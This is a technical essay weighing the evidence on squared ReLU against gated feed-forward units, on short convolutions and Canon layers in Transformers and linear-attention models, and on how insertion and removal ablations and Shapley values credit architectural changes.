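Doubling the number of weights divides the error by four with ReLU and by eight with squared ReLU. When Queiruga fitted a smooth curve with networks of 1 to 50 hidden units, the measured exponents were −2.18 for ReLU and −3.12 for squared ReLU.

Queiruga didn't test squared ReLU, but the argument should apply to it too. Above its threshold, a squared ReLU unit is also a parabola. Sums of such units are quadratic splines, for which classical theory gives the same $h^3$ rate.

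Whether this matters in a language model is much less certain. The exponents move toward zero as the number of inputs grows. On a real dataset with five inputs they were −0.25 for ReLU and −0.39 for ReGLU, but on California house prices, with eight inputs, both were −0.09. A feed-forward layer in a large model has thousands of inputs. Queiruga also notes that the functions a language model must compute may not be smooth enough to benefit.

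### Growth for large inputs

So and colleagues pointed out that squared ReLU grows quickly for large inputs but didn't test whether this is why it helps. SwiGLU also grows quadratically when both of its projections are large and positive, and several experiments in 2026 limited that growth.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, whose gate doesn't keep growing for large positive inputs. Each design had three training runs at each of two sizes. MemGLU's final loss was 0.11% lower in all three pairs of runs with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher in all three with 30 million. These differences are small, and both model sizes are tiny.

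*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models with 393 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. One used standard SwiGLU. The other capped both SwiGLU factors with the function $b \tanh(x/b)$, which is close to $x$ for small inputs and levels off at $\pm b$. The limit was 4 for the gate and 25 for the other factor, so no hidden value could exceed 100. Capping did not improve quality, though a single run of each design can't rule out a small effect.

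Fast growth may even cause problems. *PowLU* (2026) links SwiGLU's growth to outliers, extreme values inside the network. It introduces an activation that produces fewer outliers and reports results competitive with SwiGLU in models with 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters.

These experiments suggest that gated units don't need unlimited growth. That makes unlimited growth a less likely explanation for squared ReLU's performance too, although none of the experiments capped squared ReLU itself. They don't count against the quadratic shape at ordinary inputs, because a soft cap leaves that shape mostly intact.

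### Sparse activations

Squared ReLU outputs zero for exactly the same inputs as ReLU, but it makes small values smaller relative to large ones. For example, hidden values of 0.1 and 1 become 0.01 and 1, so the first now hardly matters.

*ReLU^2 Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the error from dropping the hidden units with the smallest outputs, defined as the size of the dropped part relative to the layer's full output. With squared ReLU, the error reached 20% only after 95% of the units were dropped. Dropping the same share with ReLU or ReGLU gave an error nearly twice as large.

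A trained model can run with less computation if a small extra network predicts which units will matter for a given token and the model skips the rest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their squared ReLU model could avoid 56% of its arithmetic this way while losing less than 1% in performance.

Measurements show that squared ReLU produces sparse activations, but sparsity probably isn't why the loss is lower. Plain ReLU also produces sparse activations, and it did worst of the four activation functions that Zhang and colleagues trained models with.

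### Which models use it

Some developers have adopted squared ReLU for its sparsity. *Q-Sparse* (2024), which presents a method for running language models with most activations set to zero, puts it inside a gated unit:

$$Ux \odot \max(Vx, 0)^2$$

The stated purpose is to make activations sparser, so this choice is no evidence that squared ReLU lowers the loss.

NVIDIA is the largest known user of squared ReLU. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes language models with 8 and 56 billion parameters that use it in their feed-forward layers, and cites the Primer paper for it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it in a 31.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each large feed-forward layer with many small ones and sends each token through only a few, so about 3.2 billion parameters are active per token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales the architecture to 120.6 billion parameters, and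 *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends Super's architecture to 550 billion, so both presumably use squared ReLU too.

These models show that squared ReLU can work at a far larger scale than Primer's largest test, which used 1.9 billion parameters, but not that it works better than the alternatives. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter Transformer on the same data as Nemotron-H for comparison, but both models used squared ReLU, so the comparison tests other parts of the architecture.

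We also can't tell much about stability from such runs. Training of Ultra diverged twice, meaning the loss suddenly rose. NVIDIA attributed the first divergence to imprecise arithmetic in the output layer and could not determine the cause of the second. There is no evidence here that squared ReLU caused either one, although an activation that squares its inputs is a plausible cause.

Squared ReLU is also used in the modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text. According to a copy of the project's record history on Ecosyste.ms, the time started at 45 minutes in May 2024 and fell to 31.4 minutes with the next record, through a combination of architectural modernizations and learning-rate tuning. By early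 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, and the code combined squared ReLU with a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and many other changes.

The speedrun is better evidence than a single production model, because anyone can try to replace squared ReLU and claim a record if the replacement is faster. But the competition rewards speed, so an activation can stay because it takes little compute. Contributors have also tuned the learning rates and other settings around the existing design, which puts any new activation at a disadvantage.

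### Comparisons at equal size

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of squared ReLU with plain ReLU. They trained four models that differed only in activation function: ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU or SwiGLU. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ReLU model did worse than the others throughout training. The two gated models, ReGLU and SwiGLU, had nearly identical training curves. Squared ReLU was slightly behind them in the middle of training but caught up towards the end, so a comparison that stopped early would have favored gating.

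Squared ReLU and the gated units tied in the final result, but the comparison was fairly coarse. Zhang and colleagues treat performance within 1% of the best model as comparable, and they trained only one model per activation, so they could easily have missed a small advantage either way. At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant advantage for squared ReLU over SwiGLU, which is also compatible with a tie.

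*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used a stronger ungated baseline with SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that computes $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. The gated layers were narrower, as in the calculation above, so that both kinds of layer had $8d^2$ weights. Allen-Zhu trained the models on small artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one ability, such as multi-step reasoning.

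Replacing SiLU with squared ReLU helped slightly in standard layers, but didn't necessarily make them better than gated ones. In gated layers, the same replacement made results worse. *Q-Sparse* uses this combination, so the sparsity it brings may come with worse results. The product in such a unit grows with the cube of the input, which might be part of the reason, though Allen-Zhu doesn't test this.

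Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. The differences between SiLU and squared ReLU, and between standard and gated layers, were too small to distinguish from noise. Changing only the random seed could shift one design's benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, so benchmark scores from an experiment of this size can't reveal a small advantage. Loss is less noisy, which is one reason the largest comparison so far is more informative.

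### SwiGLU's lead in normalized networks

Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), both at NVIDIA, compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six model sizes in *Training nGPT*. They trained a normalized version of the Nemotron 3 architecture, called nGPT, which rescales its weight vectors and the vectors passed between layers to length 1. Nemotron 3 is a mixture-of-experts design that replaces most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. At each size, the squared ReLU and SwiGLU models had the same number of parameters and arithmetic operations.

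| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training loss, squared ReLU | Training loss, SwiGLU | Gap in training loss | Gap in validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 1.9946 | 1.9863 | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 0.37 billion | 140 billion | 1.8648 | 1.8531 | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 1.7573 | 1.7486 | 0.50% | 0.49% |
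| 7 billion | 0.91 billion | 310 billion | 1.6849 | 1.6732 | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 1.5772 | 1.5626 | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.4682 | 1.4537 | 0.99% | 0.82% |

SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size. If the activations were equally good, SwiGLU would win all six comparisons by chance only once in 64 times, and the gaps are fairly regular. The trend is less certain for the largest models. From 14 to 30 billion parameters, the absolute gap in training loss stayed at 0.0146, and the percentage gap grew only because the loss was lower. The validation gap shrank, but the dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens, so the largest model saw most of its data at least twice.

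A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly with compute. Loshchilov and Ginsburg use a reference curve on which loss is proportional to $C^{-0.054}$, where $C$ is the amount of compute. On that curve, a squared ReLU model that wanted to match SwiGLU at the largest size would need

$$\left(\frac{1.4682}{1.4537}\right)^{1/0.054} \approx 1.20$$

times as much compute. They put the saving from SwiGLU at 20 to 25%. SwiGLU was up to 5% slower in practice, which leaves a net advantage of 15 to 20%, and they suggest making it the default activation in nGPT. At the smallest size, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.08 before subtracting the slowdown. A team training small models could reasonably prefer squared ReLU.

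This contradicts Primer's result on C4, where squared ReLU beat both ReGLU and SwiGLU. The two experiments differ in several ways:

- **Scale.** Primer's comparison used models with 110 million parameters, half as many as are active in the smallest nGPT model. The gap in nGPT generally shrinks at smaller sizes, so it might vanish or reverse at Primer's size.
- **Architecture.** Primer's comparison used an ordinary Transformer in which every token passes through all the weights.
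- **Optimizer and data.** Loshchilov and Ginsburg used a modified version of the Adam optimizer, a different learning-rate schedule and NVIDIA's own mixture of training data.

It's plausible that nGPT's normalization suits SwiGLU better than squared ReLU, because its learned scales can change the shape of SwiGLU's gate. The input to each hidden unit in nGPT is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, multiplied by a learned scale. With small inputs, SwiGLU's sigmoid stays near one half and the unit roughly multiplies its two projections, while with large inputs it behaves like ReGLU. For squared ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive number $s$ only multiplies the output by $s^2$, and if all units share the same scale, normalizing the layer's output cancels that factor. Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared the two activations only in the normalized network. The same comparison in the ordinary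 version of the Nemotron 3 architecture would settle whether normalization matters.

### Dependence on the ReLU baseline

The result of an insertion test depends on the baseline as much as on the modification. Primer's baseline used ReLU, and squared ReLU is an important improvement over it. So and colleagues found this in several settings, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed it in a model twelve times as large as those in Primer's C4 comparison.

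The benefit of squared ReLU mostly disappears when the baseline isn't ReLU. Squared ReLU seems slightly better than SiLU in ungated layers, though only on artificial tasks. When it replaces a gated unit, results range from a small gain to a loss of about 1%, and the largest and most systematic comparison is the least favorable. Squared ReLU therefore matters mainly because ReLU is weak. Squaring is one of at least two good remedies for that weakness. It is the simpler and sparser one, and often slightly faster, which is enough to explain why some developers use it.

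The starting point of Primer's search may also explain why it found squared ReLU and not gating. Squaring the output of ReLU takes one new instruction, while a gated unit with separate weights takes at least two, a second projection and a multiplication. The projection brings no benefit until the multiplication is added. A search that started from a Transformer with SwiGLU might have left the activation unchanged.

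## Synthetic tasks and large training runs on short convolutions

Squared ReLU mostly stops helping once the baseline has gated units. Primer's other main change, the short convolution on queries, keys and values, seems more robust. Extended versions of it still improve Transformers with gated units, even at 8 billion parameters. Its benefit is also easier to explain, because a convolution provides something that a single attention layer can't easily produce.

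### How a convolution shortens recall

Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Birch and later mentions "Ada" again. A good model should predict "Birch" next. The general pattern is [A][B] ... [A][?], where the missing token is B.

The second A can't retrieve B by attending to the first A, because the causal mask keeps any information about B out of the vector there. The vector at B's position identifies B, but its key also describes B, so a query for A doesn't match it.

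Plain attention solves the problem with two layers. In the first layer, B's position attends to the position just before it and copies A into its own vector. In the second layer, the query from the later A matches the key at B's position, which now contains A, and attention returns B.

A convolution does the first step directly. Take Primer's filters of width 3 and suppose that, from the current position backwards, the weights are (0, 1, 0) for the keys and (1, 0, 0) for the values. Then

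$$k'_i = k_{i-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v'_i = v_i$$

B's position now has A's key and B's value, so the later A's query matches it in a single layer. Trained filters will be less exact, but they only need to mix some of the previous token into each key.

Without convolutions, a one-layer Transformer can still do recall if attention gathers most of the context into one position and the feed-forward sub-layer does the lookup, but this takes wide vectors. Allen-Zhu measured the width needed using sequences of 500 different tokens in random order, followed by a marker and the same 500 tokens again. Each token occurs only once in the original, so copying it takes 500 rounds of finding the current token and returning the one after it. A one-layer Transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers. Two layers copied the sequence perfectly with 16 numbers, as did one layer with convolutions.

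This shows that a convolution can replace one attention layer on a simple task. Large models have dozens of layers, so saving one would help little. The benefit on harder tasks therefore needs another explanation.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu extended the idea in 2025 under the name Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. A Canon layer adds to each vector a weighted sum of itself and the three vectors before it:

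$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Each $w_j$ is a learned vector with one weight per channel, so this is a depthwise convolution of width 4 with a residual link around it. A Transformer block has four places for one:

- **A:** before attention, after the normalization
- **B:** on the queries, keys and values
- **C:** before the feed-forward sub-layer, after the normalization
- **D:** inside the feed-forward sub-layer, before the activation

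Using all four adds less than half a percent to the weights of a small model, and a smaller share in larger ones.

Primer's convolution corresponds to position B, with width 3 and no residual link. Allen-Zhu arrived at this machine-found change without knowing about Primer, and learned of it only after releasing the first version of the paper. Allen-Zhu drew directly on the code of Mamba and gated linear attention, and on an earlier experiment in which simply averaging the preceding tokens had worked surprisingly well on artificial grammars. Mamba and gated linear attention are alternatives to ordinary attention, and their short convolutions go back to a 2022 design called H3.

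This is good evidence that Primer's search found something generally useful, not just something that suited its dataset. It also suggests that researchers could have found it without the search. Depthwise convolution was one of the ready-made operations the search could choose from, and other researchers had combined convolution with attention for speech and images.

The search may not have found the best place for the convolution. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers at A and C alone, which leave the inside of attention unchanged, did much better than a convolution at B without a residual link. Removing the residual links made training slower and less stable, and adding an activation function after the convolution gave no noticeable benefit. Earlier, So and colleagues had moved their convolution in front of the projection, which is close to position A but without a residual link, and the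 difference was within the noise.

When Allen-Zhu fixed the convolution weights at random values instead of training them, the model still clearly outperformed a Transformer without Canon layers. But giving every channel the same weights, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three previous positions, can make results worse. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that random weights that differ between channels mark each position recognizably, so later layers can tell neighboring tokens apart, while identical weights blur them together. If this is right, a convolution helps mainly by making nearby tokens available, and its exact weights matter less.

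### Five synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on five synthetic tasks, the same ones used to compare activation functions. For most tasks, the models had 8 or 12 layers and vectors of 512 or 768 numbers. Each model trained from scratch on one task, and in the reasoning tasks it had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. The baseline was a Transformer with gated feed-forward layers. The gains were measured with Canon layers at all four positions.

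| Task | Ability | What the model has to do | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depo | reasoning depth | read shuffled links such as 7→2, 9→4 and 2→9, then name the item a given number of steps after 7 | 2 to 4 times as many steps |
| Brevo | reasoning breadth | read a network of dependencies and list everything one item depends on, in a valid order | about 30% larger networks |
| Capo | knowledge capacity | store facts from invented biographies, after seeing each person 100 times | 10 to 15% more |
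| Mano | knowledge manipulation | evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 | about 30% longer expressions |
| Lano | language structure | produce valid sentences of an ambiguous artificial grammar | roughly twice the difficulty |

All models had a fixed training budget, so the results show how quickly an architecture learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it.

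The gain on Depo is the most striking. In a version with questions of up to eight steps, the plain Transformer got almost all the four-step questions wrong, while the model with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. In a harder version with up to 16 steps, the plain Transformer failed completely, while the Canon model reached high accuracy on 16-step questions.

In the harder version, each name takes five to seven tokens, so one link spans 10 to 14 tokens, well beyond a window of four. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that Canon layers do more than join neighboring tokens. However, the Canon layers at each of the four positions in a block can reach three tokens back, so information can travel 12 tokens within one block, which weakens the argument. Better evidence comes from a model with Canon layers only in its first block. That block could join most of these links,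 yet the model got only a small fraction of the gain.

Easier recall doesn't explain the gain either. In some runs, Canon layers made almost no difference to how fast the model learned to answer one-step questions, but they made a large difference for questions with 2 to 16 steps.

Allen-Zhu explains this by the order in which models learn, with one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. If a model that can do three steps is frozen and new layers are added on top to learn a fourth, training fails, even though the larger network could represent the answer. The frozen layers have discarded information that was useless for three steps but necessary for four. The lower layers therefore have to keep changing while the upper ones learn, and some of those changes affect the vectors at earlier tokens. Attention can carry the training signal back to those tokens only after it has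 learned which tokens to attend to, whereas a Canon layer gives the signal a short, fixed path in every block.

This fits the results, but neither the runs with Canon layers in one block nor the learning curves measure the training signal itself, so they are stronger evidence against the simple explanation than for this alternative. The layout of the tasks may also inflate the gains, since Depo and Brevo write each fact as two adjacent names, which suits a convolution. But the layout can't explain all of the gains, because Canon layers also helped with arithmetic and stored facts.

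Canon layers can also partly replace position encoding. The baseline uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores reflect distance. Without position encoding, the Transformer scored close to zero on these tasks. Adding Canon layers raised its scores to about those of a model with both Canon layers and RoPE. The best combination was Canon layers with RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions, and the later large models used a version of it.

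### No clear gain at 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu's first results on ordinary text showed no clear gain on standard benchmarks from adding Canon layers to a Transformer with RoPE. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic studies of architectures.

Scores varied too much between random seeds to rule out a useful gain. This noise had also hidden any differences between activation functions. Eight training runs of the same Transformer differed by up to 9 points on a test of extracting information from documents. Even on a benchmark where eight runs differ by at most 3 points, the standard deviation is about 1 point, so measuring a one-point gain to within half a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 31 runs of each design. Fixing the order of the training data and changing only the initial weights did not solve the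 problem.

Some differences were large enough to see. Transformers without position encoding improved markedly with Canon layers, as did gated linear attention without its usual convolution. Both are weak baselines that lack an easy way to use nearby tokens. But every model was close to random guessing on a simple two-step task that gave three people's birth years and three statements of the form "X was born in the same year as Y", then asked when X was born. Since no model learned this skill, we can't use the scores to tell which architecture is better at learning it.

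The null result applies to benchmark accuracy. Perplexity is much less noisy, enough for So and colleagues to detect the benefit of Primer's convolution in models of only 35 million parameters. Allen-Zhu distrusts perplexity as a guide to reasoning because a model can lower it by learning surface patterns. That is a fair reason to want other tests, but architecture researchers who rely on benchmark accuracy instead give up precision for a more relevant measure.

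### Larger training runs

A follow-up paper describes 64 larger models, whose results were public by December 2025. Allen-Zhu trained 16 Transformers and 48 linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens, or two trillion for some of the smallest Transformers. One 8-billion-parameter run took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Many random seeds would have been too expensive, so Allen-Zhu instead ran each design two or three times with different learning rates.

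For the Transformers, the table gives the score without and with the Canon recipe. The average covers 13 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving.

| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 36.7% |
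| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 27.7% |

The gain from Canon layers is fairly convincing. In all four settings, the worst run with them had a higher average than the best run without them. Careless tuning of the baseline is also an unlikely explanation, because the plain 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than a similar Transformer that NVIDIA had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

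The last column shows how much sooner the Canon model reached the plain model's final MMLU score. If the plain model trained on $T$ tokens and the Canon model first reached that score after $t_C$ tokens, the saving is $1 - t_C/T$. MMLU scores jump by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so noise can affect when the Canon model first reaches the target. This hardly mattered at 8 billion parameters: smoothing the curve gave savings of 25.5 to 28.1%, and moving the target score by one point gave 26.5 to 33.9%. The 1.3-billion-parameter figures are much less certain, as moving the target gave savings of 20.6 to 46% on one trillion tokens.

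The method probably understates the saving because it compares the two models at different points in their learning rate schedules. The learning rate falls throughout training, which usually improves a model towards the end. The plain model has completed its schedule, but the Canon model reaches the target after only about 63 to 75% of its tokens, when its learning rate still has some way to fall. A Canon run planned to stop early would have lowered its learning rate sooner and might have needed even fewer tokens.

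Convolutions slow down each training step, so they save a smaller share of time than of tokens. An early implementation added about 13% to the time per step, which would reduce a 30% saving in tokens to about 20% in time. Allen-Zhu later merged the convolutions with neighboring operations and measured an overhead of only 2.1 to 3.3% on a 4-billion-parameter model. If the overhead is the same at 8 billion parameters, the convolutions would save about a quarter of the training time.

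The Canon recipe in these runs adds convolutions and also limits RoPE to a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the plain models use it on all of them. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that the large Transformer runs can't separate the effects of the two changes. The reduced RoPE may matter most for recall over long distances. With 4,000 intervening tokens of unrelated text, the Canon recipe raised the 1.3-billion-parameter models' accuracy at recalling a stated birth year from 39.8% to 93.1%, and the small-scale experiments had already linked reduced RoPE to better performance on long texts.

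The linear models offer a cleaner test of convolutions because they have no explicit position encoding to change. All of them already had a short convolution at position B, and the experiment added Canon layers at A, C and D. Gated linear attention then reached its earlier MMLU score with 62% fewer tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% fewer at 3 billion and 24% fewer at 8 billion. Convolutions can therefore substantially reduce the tokens needed without any change to position encoding, but the reduction shrank quickly with size. The Transformers show no such decline, though three sizes are too few to predict what happens in much larger models.

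The evidence for Primer's own version of the convolution remains more indirect. None of the large Transformers used a convolution only at position B, and the small-scale results suggest that most of the Canon recipe's advantage comes from convolutions at positions where Primer has none.

The large runs used better data and at least ten times as many tokens as the earlier ones, and either difference could explain why the gain became visible. The gain may have been present but hidden at 100 billion tokens, as Allen-Zhu suggests, or it may have grown with further training. Either way, a null result from one or two small runs is a weak reason to reject a modification.

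### A reduction of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2

The 48 linear models also provide a second reduction, this one of human-designed architectures. A linear model keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its memory, updates it at every token and reads from it with the current query, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Gated linear attention (GLA) lets the old memory decay and adds the new key and value. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) uses a more elaborate update, called the delta rule:

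$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{GDN:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The $\alpha_t$ control how much of the old memory remains, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly GDN writes. The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the memory already holds under the current key, so GDN writes only the correction. If nothing decays, the key has length 1 and $\beta_t$ is close to 1, reading GDN's memory with the same key returns almost exactly the new value, while GLA returns the new value plus whatever was there before. In theory, this gives GDN an advantage when facts change or keys are similar.

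To remove unrelated differences, Allen-Zhu first gave the two architectures memories of the same size and the same split of weights. Allen-Zhu also shrank an output gate that took up a third of the weights in each recurrent layer, and used the freed weights elsewhere in the layer. The resulting models, GLA5 and GDN2, were trained on the same data in the same order, with one partial exception. The table shows GDN2's lead in points.

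| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, without Canon | With Canon | MMLU, without Canon | With Canon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With Canon layers, GDN2's lead on the 13-benchmark average nearly disappears. At 8 billion parameters there was only a lead of 0.4 points to explain, so the benchmark average alone would be thin evidence. The training loss is more persuasive. Without Canon layers, GLA5 had a higher loss than GDN2 at every size, and with them the two curves nearly coincided, down to their small rises and falls. (The shared order of the data explains why the fluctuations line up, but not why the overall levels do.)

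The reduction is less complete on MMLU, where about half of GDN2's lead remained at both 3 and 8 billion parameters. The remaining 1.0 or 1.3 points could be noise, given how much MMLU scores fluctuate, or a real contribution of the delta rule.

Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what the delta rule adds on standard benchmarks is local mixing, the direct transfer of information between nearby tokens. The reasoning is that a modification should add little if it supplies something the model already has. Among the linear models, GLA5, which has the simplest memory, gained the most from Canon layers, and GDN2 gained roughly half as much. General diminishing returns can't fully explain the pattern, because at 1.3 billion parameters GDN2 and Mamba2 started with almost the same average (58.0 and 58.1), but GDN2 gained 1.4 points and Mamba2 gained nothing.

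Mamba2 updates its memory with a rule taken from state-space models, a family of recurrent systems. In the earlier study, Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's built-in convolution, and its performance fell to about the level of GLA without a convolution, both on the synthetic tasks and in the 1.3-billion-parameter models. By this test, the small convolution contributed more to Mamba2's performance than its defining state-space update did. Removing GDN's convolution hardly affected it in the 1.3-billion-parameter models. On the synthetic tasks, the removal ruined GDN's arithmetic and grammar but left its reasoning over given facts largely intact.

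The larger runs complicate the account of Mamba2. With Canon layers in both models, GLA5 was ahead of Mamba2 at all three sizes, by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, whereas they should have been level if Mamba2's extra machinery were only another form of local mixing. Canon layers also lowered Mamba2's MMLU score at 1.3 billion parameters from 45.4 to 43.1. This may be because Allen-Zhu halved Mamba2's usual depth and added feed-forward layers to make the comparison even, and didn't give it the smaller output gate that improved the other two. The results show that this version of Mamba2 has no advantage over simple gated linear attention, but they don't show that a convolution accounts for everything Mamba2 does.

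### Recall in linear models

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 also had higher benchmark averages than the Transformers at every size. But linear models did worse than the Transformers at retrieving a fact surrounded by unrelated text. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of extra text, the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models with 8 billion parameters scored between 94.9% and 98.2%, and the worst of the smallest ones scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model of any size exceeded 73.3%, while both 8-billion-parameter Transformers stayed above 97%.

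The cause seems to be that the linear models are slow to learn which facts to keep, since the question comes only at the end. A Transformer doesn't face this problem because it keeps every token available. Lack of memory is an unlikely cause, since each block of the largest linear models stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require.

The delta rule is designed to store and correct associations, so if it helps anywhere, it should help here, but it gave no consistent advantage. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, GDN2 scored 68.2% and GLA5 66.6% at 8 billion parameters, but at 3 billion GLA5 scored 71.4% and GDN2 54.9%. This supports reducing GDN to something simpler. However, a reduction holds only for the abilities that have been measured, since even attention would seem unnecessary if judged only by the 13-benchmark average.

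### Use in recent models

Short convolutions are already common in large models, mostly because they are built into linear-attention and state-space layers such as GDN and Mamba-2. Hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1 combine these layers with attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use both Mamba-2 layers and squared ReLU, so they include changes similar to Primer's two main ones, although the convolution came through H3.

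Two large models from 2026 also add short convolutions around ordinary attention. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active per token. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the convolutions are meant to handle local information so that the attention and expert layers don't have to. Inkling also replaces RoPE with a learned adjustment to the attention scores based on distance.

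Each of its 66 layers has four convolutions of width 4, which act on the keys, the values, and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sub-layers before those outputs rejoin the residual link. Allen-Zhu reports a similar arrangement in Marin, an open model with 535 billion parameters, but without the convolution on the values. Convolving the keys but not the values fits the recall example, where the key has to carry the previous token and the value can stay as it is. Neither model has a convolution at position D. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send neighboring tokens to different experts, so a convolution inside the feed-forward layer would be awkward to build.

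Like NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU, these models show that the change works at very large scale, but not how much it helps. Raschka, who compared Inkling's architecture with those of similar models, points out that its release includes no ablation of the convolutions, so it is unknown how much they contribute to the model's quality or training stability.

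## Limits of testing one change at a time

If Inkling's developers had published an ablation of its short convolutions, the ablation would show only how much the convolutions add to a model that already has all of Inkling's other parts. The same convolutions might help a plainer model much more or much less. An insertion test and a removal test each measure a change in one setting, so their results can differ completely.

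### Overlap and synergy

Suppose a discovered design differs from its baseline by two changes, A and B. The table gives the losses in two invented cases.

| | Baseline | A only | B only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| Synergy | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

In the first case, A and B are largely redundant. Adding either one to the baseline lowers the loss by 0.10, but removing either from the full design raises it by only 0.01. The two changes together lower the loss by 0.11, while the insertion results add up to 0.20 and the removal results to 0.02. A researcher who ran only removal tests might decide that neither change matters, drop both and lose the whole gain.

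The reduction also isn't unique. A alone recovers 91% of the gain (0.10 of 0.11), and so does B alone. If A is an elaborate new mechanism and B is a small tweak, a paper can truthfully report the 91% for A without mentioning that B recovers just as much. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) warns of this risk, that sophisticated components get credit for gains that minor modifications produce.

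In the second case, neither change helps without the other. Insertion tests measure a gain of zero for each change, and removal tests measure 0.10 for each. The removal results add up to 0.20, twice the real gain.

Sometimes change B can't be made without change A. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, points out that comparing the baseline with the full design then doesn't show whether B helps. That requires a run with A alone. For example, if the baseline has a loss of 3.00 and the full design 2.90, A alone might have reached 2.85, in which case B does harm.

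For two changes, comparing the two kinds of test measures the interaction exactly. Let $g(S)$ be the gain over the baseline from adding the changes in $S$. For A, the removal result minus the insertion result is

$$\big[g(AB) - g(B)\big] - g(A) = g(AB) - g(A) - g(B)$$

The difference between the two tests for A is −0.09 in the overlap case and +0.10 in the synergy case. With more than two changes, this difference is the sum of all interactions that involve A, and these can cancel. If A has a synergy of 0.05 with B and an overlap of 0.05 with C, both tests give the same result for A even though its effect depends on whether B and C are present. Agreement between the tests therefore suggests that the changes are independent but doesn't prove it.

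### Shapley values

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the gain by averaging over all orders in which someone could add the changes. For $n$ changes,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[g(P_i \cup \{i\}) - g(P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ contains the changes that come before $i$ in a given order. In the overlap case, A contributes 0.10 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.055. B gets the same, and the two add up to the real gain of 0.11. Shapley values always add up in this way, whereas insertion and removal results generally don't.

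An insertion test measures a change's contribution only when it comes first, and a removal test only when it comes last. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes both tests as averages that put all their weight on a single contribution. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) gives the extreme example of two components that play the same critical role when only one is necessary. Removal tests score both at zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive.

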